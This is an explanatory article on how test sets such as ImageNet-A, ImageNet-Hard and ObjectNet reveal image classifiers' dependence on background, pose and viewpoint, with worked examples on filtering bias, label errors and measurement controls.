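# Selected and controlled test sets that reveal how image classifiers depend on background, pose and viewpoint

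## How image classifiers are tested and what reliance means

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "chair", "airplane" or "Burmese cat". Most classifiers in this research were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and researchers usually judge them by how often they label other ImageNet photographs correctly. The best scores rose steadily from 2013 to 2020 and then levelled off, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

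A high test score does not show which features of an image a classifier relies on. It may recognise a chair by its legs and backrest, or partly by the dining table next to it and the eye-level angle from which people tend to photograph chairs. Researchers have therefore built test sets with images such as chairs lying on their sides or airplanes parked in front of buildings, to measure how much classifiers depend on background, pose and viewpoint.

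### How ImageNet accuracy is computed

An image classifier computes a score for every label on its list and predicts the label with the highest score. ImageNet's list has 1,000 labels, including 120 dog breeds. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to raise the score of the correct label. The classification data give one label for each image and do not mark where the object is.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the challenge's organisers collected its images. They entered the name of each class into several image search engines, along with synonyms and translations into Chinese, Dutch, Italian and Spanish. They then paid online workers to confirm that each image showed the object. The organisers' own check of 1,500 test images found five labelling errors. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images,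 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers never released the test labels, so research papers report results on the validation images, which came from the same kind of search as the training images.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's most probable label is correct. A model that correctly classifies 40,000 of the 50,000 validation images has a top-1 accuracy of 80%. This measure can count a reasonable answer as an error, such as "apple" for a photograph that shows both a strawberry and an apple but is labeled "strawberry". The yearly ImageNet competition allowed for this with top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true label is among the model's five most probable labels.

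In 2011 the organisers added a task in which the algorithm also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance "rather than its image context", as Russakovsky and colleagues put it. This test is limited, because a model could draw the box in the right place and still choose the label partly from the grass outside it.

### Why a test from the same source rewards the wrong cue

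Suppose that nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. Grass is then a *spurious cue* for the label "cow", a feature that occurs with the label in the data but does not make the animal a cow. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where the classifier should rely on the body of the car and the highway is the spurious cue. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using the highway, as long as the highway predicts the label. An ordinary test does not penalize this either. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, the test cows also stand on grass, and a model that has learned to detect grass scores well on them.

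*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails when conditions change. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons switched places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

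At least three rules fit the original images in this toy problem. A classifier could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same arrangement cannot distinguish these rules, however many images it contains, because that requires images on which the rules disagree. The toy problem establishes this point but is little evidence of how often real classifiers take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, could not have learned the shortcut in this example.

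*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial labelling service for three photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, the closest label was "mammal". These photographs illustrate the failure but are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

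Beery and colleagues measured a classifier's error rate on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Each camera therefore has its own nearly constant background. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations. It mislabeled 19.06% of the pictures from the familiar locations and 41.04% of those from the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Since cropping removes most of the scenery, background alone probably does not explain the gap. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations.

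### Dataset bias

This concern predates today's neural networks. In 2011 Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It got 39% right, against 8% for guessing. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, it should have done little better than guessing. Given only cropped images of cars from five collections, it got 61% right, against 20% for guessing. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, while ImageNet had a disproportionate number of racing cars.

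Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures of cars in six collections and scored them by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when a model ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. The average was 53.4 when training and test pictures came from the same collection, and 27.5 when they came from different ones. They traced part of the drop to *selection bias*, where certain kinds of scene are overrepresented in a collection, and part to *capture bias*, where photographers tend to take similar pictures of similar things. For example, almost all the mugs returned by an image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. They also noted that if every boat in the data floats on water, a classifier can't easily learn to recognize the boat rather than the water. Their remedy was to add many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats.

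Networks can still tell which collection an image came from when the collections are larger. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks and three huge web collections, and reached 84.7% accuracy where chance would give 33.3%. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. They took this as a sign that networks learn real, generalisable differences between the collections.

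Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that reading. The three collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing every image to a common format leaves faint traces of that size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave the trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels, and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to the collection where small images are common. They then grouped the real images by visual content, without using the collections' names, and the groups matched the true sources only 46.95% of the time.

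That last figure may understate the difference in content, since pictures can fall into natural groups (beaches, dogs, kitchens) unrelated to their source. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 66.91%, although resizing traces may also have helped it. Either way, a good part of the 84.7% seems to come from image processing.

*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a related check, in which Model and Shamir (2015) cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background containing no part of the object from each picture. If a classifier can label these patches better than chance, the collection contains a signal unrelated to the object. Anyone comparing a model's accuracy on two sets of images therefore has to check what else differs between them. Test sets that involve cutting and pasting are especially prone to this problem.

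### Background, pose and viewpoint

A wooden chair stands upright in a kitchen and is photographed from the front at eye level. Photographing it upright on a beach, from the same side and height, changes only the *background*. Tipping it onto its side in the kitchen changes the *pose*, which is the object's orientation or position in the scene. Leaving it upright in the kitchen and photographing it from the top of a ladder changes the *viewpoint*, which is the position from which the photo is taken.

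Pose and viewpoint are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect on an object's visible shape. Turning a kitchen chair by ninety degrees and walking a quarter of a circle around it may both produce a side view. But walking around the chair also brings another wall of the kitchen into the picture and changes the direction of the light relative to the camera. For an object that floats in front of an empty backdrop under even lighting, changes in pose and changes in viewpoint produce the same set of images.

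Background, pose and viewpoint rarely vary one at a time in everyday photographs. Chairs lying on their side, for example, probably appear more often in garages and on rubbish heaps than in dining rooms. If a classifier fails on such pictures, the cause may be the pose, the surroundings or both, and the pictures alone are not enough to tell which.

### Reliance as a difference between two accuracies

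*Reliance* on a factor is the change in a model's accuracy when that factor changes and all else stays fixed. For the background it is

reliance = accuracy on objects in their usual surroundings − accuracy on the same objects in other surroundings.

Keeping everything else fixed is hard. To put an object on a new background, a researcher usually has to cut it out of one photograph and paste it into another. The resulting *composite* may have rough edges or other flaws that no camera produces. If accuracy falls, these flaws may be the cause. Researchers can account for this with a *matched control*, an image made by the same cutting and pasting but with the kind of background the object had before.

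In a hypothetical example, a researcher has photographs of 100 objects and tests one classifier on three versions of each. The first version is the original photograph. For the second, she cuts out the object, fills the hole and pastes the object back in the same place. For the third, she pastes the object onto a randomly chosen background that has been cut and filled in the same way.

| Version of the 100 images | Correct labels | Change from the row above |
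|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 90 | |
| Objects pasted back into their own surroundings | 84 | −6 |
| Objects pasted onto random backgrounds | 66 | −18 |

Accuracy falls by 24 points in all. Six of those points come from the pasting, because the background stayed the same in that step. The other 18 measure the classifier's reliance on the background. Without the middle row, the researcher would have attributed all 24 points to the background and overstated the reliance by a third.

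*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced a set of such edited images called ImageNet-9. The paper applies the same subtraction and calls the result the "BG-gap". Its control is a little looser than the one in the example, because each object is placed on a background typical of its class, not necessarily the one from its own photograph.

The figure of 18 is imprecise because it comes from only 100 objects. Suppose the classifier's answers went from right to wrong for 21 objects on the random backgrounds and from wrong to right for 3. The net loss is 18, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way (the standard error is the square root of 24 − 18²/100, or 4.6 points, and the margin is roughly twice that). A study needs thousands of images to compare two classifiers whose reliance differs by a few points.

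The control may also be imperfect. A kettle photographed by a kitchen window will match the light and scale of a kitchen better than those of a snowfield, and some of the 18 points could reflect this mismatch.

The choice of replacement background also matters. A random photograph removes the helpful cue but may add a misleading one, such as a runway behind a teapot. Plain backgrounds avoid this. For example, the control images in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) show cut-out objects on black, white or random noise. These images may differ from the classifier's training images in other ways, so the two kinds of replacement may give different estimates of reliance.

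Finally, a difference can be small simply because the classifier had little accuracy to lose. For example, a classifier that labels the same 10 of the 100 objects correctly in every version has a reliance of zero. Reliance can therefore be interpreted only alongside the starting accuracy.

### Five ways to build the test images

Researchers have five main ways to get images that test which cues a classifier relies on. They can collect many photographs and keep those that a chosen model misclassifies, as in ImageNet-A, which Basart (2021) covers in a chapter of *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*. They can stage photographs, as in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in random rooms, rotations and viewpoints. They can edit existing photographs or generate new ones to place an object on another background. They can render a three-dimensional model of an object and search for poses that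 the classifier gets wrong. Or they can sort existing photographs by background and pose.

Rendering offers the tightest control, because software can turn a chair by ten degrees without changing the light, the camera or the room. Editing can change the background while keeping the object, its pose and the viewpoint fixed, though it leaves traces. Generating new images does the same only if the generator does not change the object. Staging relies on random assignment, because the other factors vary from one photograph to the next. Random assignment breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings, so averages over many photographs can separate the effects of the factors. Selection by failure and sorting hold nothing fixed, so a photograph that a model got wrong may differ from an easy one in background, lighting, pose and object size all at once.

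## Photographs kept because a classifier failed on them

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unedited photographs that image classifiers of its time almost always got wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it by *adversarial filtering*, which means collecting many examples and keeping those that a chosen model, the *filter model*, gets wrong. They reasoned that a classifier can get easy photographs right by using simple spurious cues, such as the grass behind a cow. Removing every photograph that the filter model gets right should therefore remove those that can be classified using such cues.

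### How the filter worked

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two of them would be a glaring error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier, by contrast, is a minor error. They left out classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house", and classes that usually appear as the background of a picture, such as "valley".

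Next they downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, where users upload and label pictures of wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. They needed a large supply because ImageNet's own test images would have left some classes with no photographs after the first round of filtering.

The filter models were two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. Both had learned from ImageNet. One then received further training on the 200 classes alone, while the other kept its original 1,000 outputs, of which the filter used only the 200 that mattered. Each model classified ten crops of every photograph: the four corners, the centre, and the mirror images of these five. A photograph stayed in only if it met two conditions:

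- Neither model gave the correct label for any of the ten crops.
- Neither model gave the correct label a confidence above 15%.

The confidence limit removes near misses. If a model gave "mantis" 30% and "dragonfly" 20% for a photograph of a dragonfly, its answer would be wrong, but the limit would still exclude the photograph.

Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others, so Hendrycks and colleagues allowed each confusion at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list picked photographs from this shortlist by hand. Basart, a co-author, explains that each photograph had to show an object of only one class and show it recognisably.

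The paper gives the counts for dragonflies:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| Both filter models fail | 8,925 | 11% |
| At most 15 photographs per confusion | 1,452 | 16% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 6% |

About one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs reached the final set, so a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-A does not measure how often it fails on dragonflies in general. The 11% in the second row is the closest figure to a failure rate, but it includes photographs that a user had mislabelled or in which the dragonfly was barely visible, and it excludes the near misses.

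The later stages also change the mix of mistakes. Each wrong label can account for at most 15 photographs, so a shortlist of 1,452 dragonfly photographs must include at least 97 different wrong labels. Rare mistakes therefore count for almost as much as common ones. The students then chose 80 photographs, although the authors report that hundreds more would have been good enough.

The filter also discarded the 72,488 dragonfly photographs that the models got right or nearly right, so it is hard to tell what causes the failures. Suppose half of the 80 dragonflies in the set are sitting on a twig. Twigs would be a plausible cause only if they were less common among the discarded photographs, which the set does not include.

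Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much the photographs in ImageNet-A differ overall from ImageNet's. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the average and spread of the features that a network computes from them. The distance was about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test images, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of these. The photographs clearly differ from ImageNet's, but we cannot tell from a single number whether the difference lies in the background, pose, object size or camera.

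The paper also introduces ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. It tests whether a model is less confident on unfamiliar objects, not how it depends on background or pose.

### What the first tests found

The results in this part are for models from 2021 and earlier. Ordinary classifiers correctly labelled about 90% or more of ImageNet's own photographs of the 200 classes. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch did no better. They then tried to raise the score by altering the training images (*data augmentation*), adding training data, and changing the network's design.

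| What they changed | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Nothing (newly trained ResNet-50) | 2.2% |
| **Training images** | |
| Tiny pixel changes designed to mislead the model | 1.7% |
| Textures taken from works of art | 2.3% |
| A hidden patch in each image (Cutout) | 4.4% |
| Two images and their labels blended together (Mixup) | 6.6% |
| A piece of one image pasted into another (CutMix) | 7.3% |
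| **Earlier training on other data** | |
| Places365, a large collection of scenes | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images | 11.4% |
| **Design of the network** | |
| 152 layers instead of 50 (ResNet-152) | 6.1% |
| Redesigned layers (Res2Net-50) | 14.6% |
| Redesigned layers and 152 of them (Res2Net-152) | 22.4% |
| A vision transformer, which uses no convolutions (DeiT-base) | 28.2% |

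CutMix gained only five points, even though it puts parts of objects into foreign surroundings, which should weaken the link between an object and its usual background. Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of the set, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. The training portion had only about 30 photographs per class, and the limit on repeated confusions had made the mistakes as varied as possible, so there was probably no common pattern to learn.

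They concluded that better network designs were the most promising way forward. But the models in the last rows of the table differ from ResNet-50 in training as well as design. Hendrycks and colleagues point out, for example, that DeiT's training includes Mixup, which on its own had raised ResNet-50's score by about four points.

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 designs with the same settings. The top five on ImageNet-A were Swin-B (a transformer), ResNeXt-101, Swin-S, RegNetX-6400M and ResNet-152. DeiT-base was also tested but ranked lower. In the original results, where training differed, it had scored 28.2%, against 10.2% for ResNeXt-101 and 6.1% for ResNet-152. Much of its lead therefore seems to have come from training. Design may still matter, since a transformer came first, but a ranking does not show how much.

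Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that humans classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The estimate came from their own graduate students, who had memorised the classes and picked photographs they found recognisable. People who had never seen the class list might do considerably worse, so the figure is best read as a check that most of the photographs are solvable.

### How far classifiers share their errors

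Difficulty *transfers* when examples chosen because they are hard for one model are also hard for models that weren't used to choose them. Hendrycks and colleagues took the 2% score as evidence that classifiers share weaknesses.

Suppose that models A and B each misclassify 24% of the candidate photographs, roughly ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet, and that their errors are independent. B would then also misclassify 24% of the photographs A got wrong, so it would score 76% on them. If A and B made exactly the same errors, B would score 0%, which is far closer to the observed 2%.

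Part of this closeness, however, comes from the strictness of the filter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are so hard that every model fails on them, and each model also fails by accident on 5% of the other 800. Each model again fails on 24% of the total. A fails on the 200 hard photographs and 40 easy ones. B gets 38 of those 40 right, so it scores 38 out of 240, or 16%.

Now suppose the filter keeps a photograph only if A misclassifies it in two unrelated tests. All 200 hard photographs remain, but only 2 of the 800 easy ones do (5% of 5%), and B's score drops to about 1%. The drop comes entirely from the change in filter, since the models share exactly as many errors as before.

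The ImageNet-A filter had several such repeated tests: ten crops, two models and the confidence limit. These tests overlap a great deal, so they remove accidental failures less thoroughly than in the example, but they still lower the score. Selection by hand may have lowered it further, if the students preferred striking mistakes to dull ones. The models clearly share many of their errors, since independent errors would have given a score of 76% or more, but the 2% figure doesn't measure how much they share.

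Whether the difficulty transfers to new models also depends on how transfer is defined. Basart counts the difficulty as transferring when a new model does not score significantly better than the filter model. It transfers to DenseNet-121 by this standard, but not to DeiT-base, which scores 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the difficulty transfers to vision transformers too, but this is true only in the weaker sense that DeiT-base scores far below the 90% that is normal for these classes.

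### Whether the background causes the failures

After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several types of failure. Some involve the surroundings. Classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Others involve shape. Thin radiating lines led a classifier to predict "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders), and a bicycle was labelled a tricycle. Colour and texture also caused errors. For photographs of one swimming alligator, the predictions included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

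As support, the paper shows Grad-CAM heatmaps. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each part of an image raises or lowers the score for the label the model predicted. The parts that raise it appear in red. If the model predicted "nail" and the red area lies on a wooden plank, the plank contributed to the prediction.

These observations have no control. A heatmap shows which parts of an image supported a wrong prediction, but the model might have failed on the same object against any background. The word "background" also covers two different faults. A classifier that predicts "hummingbird" for a feeder with no bird at it is using a spurious cue, while one that predicts "digital clock" for a toaster beside a digital clock has named another object in the photograph.

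Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested the claim more directly in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They began by comparing ImageNet's photographs of stingrays and red foxes with those in ImageNet-A. In ImageNet-A, the surroundings were more cluttered, the animals often filled less of the frame, and some stingrays lay on the shore or hung in the air instead of swimming.

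They then made heatmaps for 100 random photographs from ImageNet-A, 6 of which their classifier labeled correctly. In about 70% of the failures, the area that supported the wrong label did not overlap with the object, but the heatmap for the correct label often highlighted it. The classifier had apparently detected some sign of the stingray, but the rest of the scene had more influence on the label it chose.

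#### Isolating the object

To reduce the influence of the background, Li and colleagues first used object detectors, which locate and label the objects in an image. They took the detector's most confident label as the answer. With images of the same size, accuracy rose from 3.9% for a plain ResNet-50 to 10.2% for a detector built on it, and from 7.4% to 22.3% for ResNeXt-101. Some of this gain may come from the detectors' extra training on ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects.

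Another of their tests avoids this problem. A detector proposed 20 regions of each photograph, and EfficientNet-B7, a stronger classifier that had not been trained on boxes, labelled each region. The label with the highest confidence counted as the answer. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 45.7%.

Ten volunteers then cropped the photographs by hand, so that little more than the object remained.

| Classifier | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
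|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with added adversarial images | 44.7% | 59.6% |

The first row exaggerates the effect of the background. The filter kept only photographs on which ResNet-50 failed, so ResNet-50's score could only go up. Students who failed a multiple-choice exam would on average do better on a second try even if they had learned nothing, because bad luck contributed to their first result. In the same way, almost any change to these photographs would turn some of ResNet-50's wrong answers into right ones. The filter did not use the other classifiers, so their gains of 11 to 29 points are better evidence of the background's effect.

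Cropping also enlarges the object, because the software scales every image to a fixed size before the network classifies it. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ResNet-50 with the objects kept at roughly their original size, and accuracy fell from 25.2% to 16.9%. They attribute the first 16.9 points mainly to the removal of the background and the other 8.3 mainly to the larger size. This split is approximate because the network accepts only certain image sizes, so an object of 107 by 73 pixels became 112 by 112. The small images may also have lowered accuracy, since the network was trained on larger ones.

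Even with the enlarged crops, ResNet-50 still got three quarters of the photographs wrong. It did particularly badly on the 2,140 photographs in which the object stretched across more than half the frame. These had less background to remove, and cropping at the original size brought accuracy to only 11.9%. Something other than the background must explain most of these failures. Li and colleagues show a chameleon that the network labelled "lynx" and a red fox that it labelled "flamingo", and suggest that the animals' unusual outlines caused the errors. They did not sort the photographs by pose or viewpoint, so their results do not show how much either contributes.

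A second set, ImageNet-A-Plus, reduces the role of the background. It excludes photographs with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised once cropped. The remaining 3,286 were cropped until the object filled about as much of the frame as is usual for its class in ImageNet. The best classifier in the table above scored 35.5% on these photographs before cropping and 49.6% after.

Li and colleagues also tested people from outside the project. Four adults studied three photographs of each class, and two of them then labelled at least 90% of a sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. These two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 photographs from ImageNet-A-Plus. There were 47 photographs that both got wrong. Their scores can't be compared directly with the 90% scored by Hendrycks's students, because ImageNet-A-Plus went through the filter twice. But the best classifier scored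 almost 30 percentage points lower than they did on photographs with an ordinary amount of background, which again suggests causes in the object itself.

#### The same zoom on ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues did not try the same cropping on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so their results don't show whether cropping would help with photographs in general. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *ImageNet-Hard*. They scaled every photograph to 36 sizes and cut nine crops from each scaled version, on a three-by-three grid, which gave 324 views per photograph, some enlarged and some reduced.

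In one experiment, a classifier labelled many enlarged views of a photograph, and the label with the highest confidence in any view counted as its answer. This procedure does not use the correct label. The researchers had selected the views by how useful they were on ordinary ImageNet, not on ImageNet-A.

| Classifier | ImageNet, standard view | ImageNet, enlarged views | ImageNet-A, standard view | ImageNet-A, enlarged views |
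|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 73.2% | 0.2% | 16.1% |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 75.8% | 74.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| CLIP (a model trained on images and text) | 75.0% | 70.0% | 71.3% | 76.6% |

Enlarging the photographs lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by one to five points and raised it on ImageNet-A by five to sixteen. The benefit is therefore specific to ImageNet-A, where the object is often small or surrounded by distractions. Taesiri and colleagues found support for this when they ran a detector that recognizes 1,203 kinds of object on photographs of the same classes from both sets. It detected more objects per photograph in ImageNet-A.

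Removing the background also has opposite effects on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-A. When Taesiri and colleagues masked everything outside the object's box in ordinary ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 76% to 68%. Ordinary backgrounds thus seem to help the classifier on balance, although part of the drop may occur because masked images look unnatural. On ImageNet-A, removing the background raised accuracy. Keeping only photographs that a classifier got wrong should produce this pattern, because it excludes those whose background led to the right answer. ImageNet-A can show that backgrounds sometimes mislead classifiers, but measuring how much classifiers rely on backgrounds also requires photographs in which the background helped.

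Taesiri and colleagues also compared the nine grid positions and found that the centre was the most useful. They counted a photograph as solved from a position if at least one view from there led to the correct label. On ImageNet-A, the share of photographs ResNet-50 solved was about 25 percentage points higher from the centre than from the worst other position. On ordinary ImageNet, the difference was at most about five points. Enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and cropping it to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.6%. A model could therefore do better on ImageNet-A by concentrating on the centre of the frame, without improving at recognising objects in unusual forms. Zooming in on the centre lowered CLIP's accuracy, however.

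In the same study, ResNet-50 solves 66.7% of ImageNet-A when a photograph counts as solved if any of its 324 views leads to the correct label. This figure is harder to interpret because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so guessing a different class each time would always find the right one within 324 attempts. With the 36 most useful views, such guessing would solve 18% of the photographs, while ResNet-50 solves 55.7%. That is well above chance, even though the researchers used the correct labels to choose the 36 views.

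ResNet-50 failed on a third of the photographs in ImageNet-A in all 324 views, so better framing alone would probably not have helped. An unusual pose, an unusual form or a wrong label could explain these failures.

### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

If a photograph has the wrong label, a classifier that recognises the object appears to fail. A filter that keeps the photographs a classifier fails on will therefore keep most of the mislabelled ones.

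Suppose that 2% of 10,000 candidates have a wrong label, and that the filter model "fails" on 95% of these and on 10% of the rest:

| | Candidates | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 200 | 190 |
| Correct label | 9,800 | 980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,170 |

Of the 1,170 photographs that the filter keeps, 190 have a wrong label. That is 16%, eight times the share among the candidates.

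Human review can remove most of the wrong labels. If reviewers catch nine out of ten and keep everything else, 19 wrong labels remain among 999 photographs, or 2%. The students' review of ImageNet-A may have left a similar share. While cropping the photographs, Li and colleagues' volunteers dropped 127 of the 7,500 (1.7%) because the photographs showed objects of several classes or the volunteers could not find the object named in the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and the "cucumber" slices in another were eyeshades. The volunteers were asked to draw boxes, not to check labels, so there may be more such cases.

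The 1.7% of photographs that are faulty could account for up to about a third of the errors of a model that scores 95%, but they hardly matter for a model that scores 2%.

A more accurate filter model increases the share of mislabelled photographs in the set. If the model in the example failed on only 2% of the correctly labelled photographs, the filter would keep 196 real failures and the same 190 mislabelled photographs. Almost half of the set would be mislabelled before any review.

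### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images in ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and several related collections. They had CLIP classify 324 views of each image and kept it only if CLIP failed on every view. They intended this to exclude images that are hard merely because the object is small or off-centre.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP fails in all 324 views | | 13,925 |
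| Unusable images, such as entirely black ones | 295 | 13,630 |
| Images whose label the reviewers did not confirm | 2,280 | 11,350 |
| Images from classes that overlap, such as "tub" and "bathtub" | 370 | 10,980 |

Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels, about 1,600 images, are still faulty. Counting the images they removed, close to a third of the images on which CLIP failed were unusable or had a doubtful label. The true share of wrong labels may be somewhat lower, because the reviewers followed strict rules and rejected images on which they disagreed.

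The best classifier in the study, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0% on ImageNet-Hard, compared with 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues had a language model sort its errors by comparing the wrong label with the correct one. The two labels were related in 39.4% of the errors, as with "bucket" and "barrel". In the rest, the labels were less closely related, such as "plectrum" for a llama. Taesiri and colleagues say these errors often involve abstract images or objects in unusual poses or forms. But ImageNet-Hard also contains sketches and photographs with artificial snow and fog, so the overall score doesn't measure the effect of pose or background alone.

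The scores also depend heavily on which model did the filtering, so it is unfair to compare that model with others on the same test set. CLIP, the filter model for ImageNet-Hard, scored 1.9% on it, and a close relative that takes larger images scored 2.0%, while ResNet-50 scored 14.7%. On ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 was the filter model, CLIP scored 71.3% and ResNet-50 scored 0.2%. ResNet-50 also scored below AlexNet, a network from 2012 that scored 1.8% on ImageNet-A and is almost 20 points worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet.

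## Household objects photographed in random rooms, rotations and viewpoints

ObjectNet is a test set of 50,000 photographs that people took in their own homes, following random instructions about where to put an object, how to turn it and where to hold the camera. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, took the idea of randomizing these conditions from controlled experiments in other sciences. If a teapot is randomly assigned to stand upright in a kitchen or lie on its side in a bedroom, neither the room nor the pose helps a classifier guess that it is a teapot. Unlike the photographs in ImageNet-A, those in ObjectNet weren't selected because a classifier got them wrong.

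### How the photographs were staged

Barbu and colleagues started with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were unsuitable, such as beds (hard to move) and fire alarms (a safety risk), and 52 that were too rare, such as golf clubs. Of the remaining 313 classes, 113 are also in ImageNet.

The photographers were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw ten object names and picked something they had at home. Uncommon objects came up more often in these lists, which kept the classes similar in size. The instructions described most objects only in words, because a picture might have led workers to choose objects that looked like it. The worker then received three random instructions:

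- **Room:** kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom.
- **Rotation:** one of 50 orientations, spread over all the directions in which an object can point.
- **Viewpoint:** from the top, from the side, or at an angle of 45 degrees.

Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the worker's phone displayed an animated box whose faces were labeled with sides of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The box started in an ordinary position and turned to the required one, then stayed on the camera screen so the worker could line up the object with it. Workers got to within about 20 degrees of the required rotation, depending on the axis. Some held the object in place and others propped it up.

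Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers, had each one checked by hand and discarded about 48%. About 23% were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. Another 20% came from sites where many workers shared the same rooms, and about 10% mostly showed the wrong room. These groups overlap. The checkers kept photographs that were merely hard to recognise, since removing them would have made the set easier for people.

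The final set has about 160 photographs per class. Its poses are less random than the instructions specified, because some objects are hard to balance on end and workers are more likely to hold some objects than others. The backgrounds are also limited to four kinds of room, so ObjectNet cannot test whether a classifier recognizes objects in other settings, such as a chair on a beach.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the photographs to adjust the parameters of any model. Each photograph has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove just before a test. The border makes it easier to tell whether a photograph is in someone's training data. Anyone who posts one of the photographs online must leave the border on, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

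### What the first tests found

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. (They call the classifiers "object detectors", although these models do not locate objects.) Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs of the same classes.

ResNet-152, for example, had a top-1 accuracy of 29%. It recognised 60% to 80% of the photographs in classes such as plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. Newer classifiers did better on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the gap in accuracy between the two showed no sign of closing. In a written response to reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, the researchers said that each one-point gain on ImageNet came with a one-point gain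 on ObjectNet.

People did much better in a preliminary test, in which seven of them named the objects in photographs and were right about 95% of the time. The photographs they consistently got wrong showed either an unusual example of the object or a viewpoint that hid its shape. The comparison favours people, however, because they could answer in their own words and name several objects, while a classifier had to rank the one correct label first out of 1,000.

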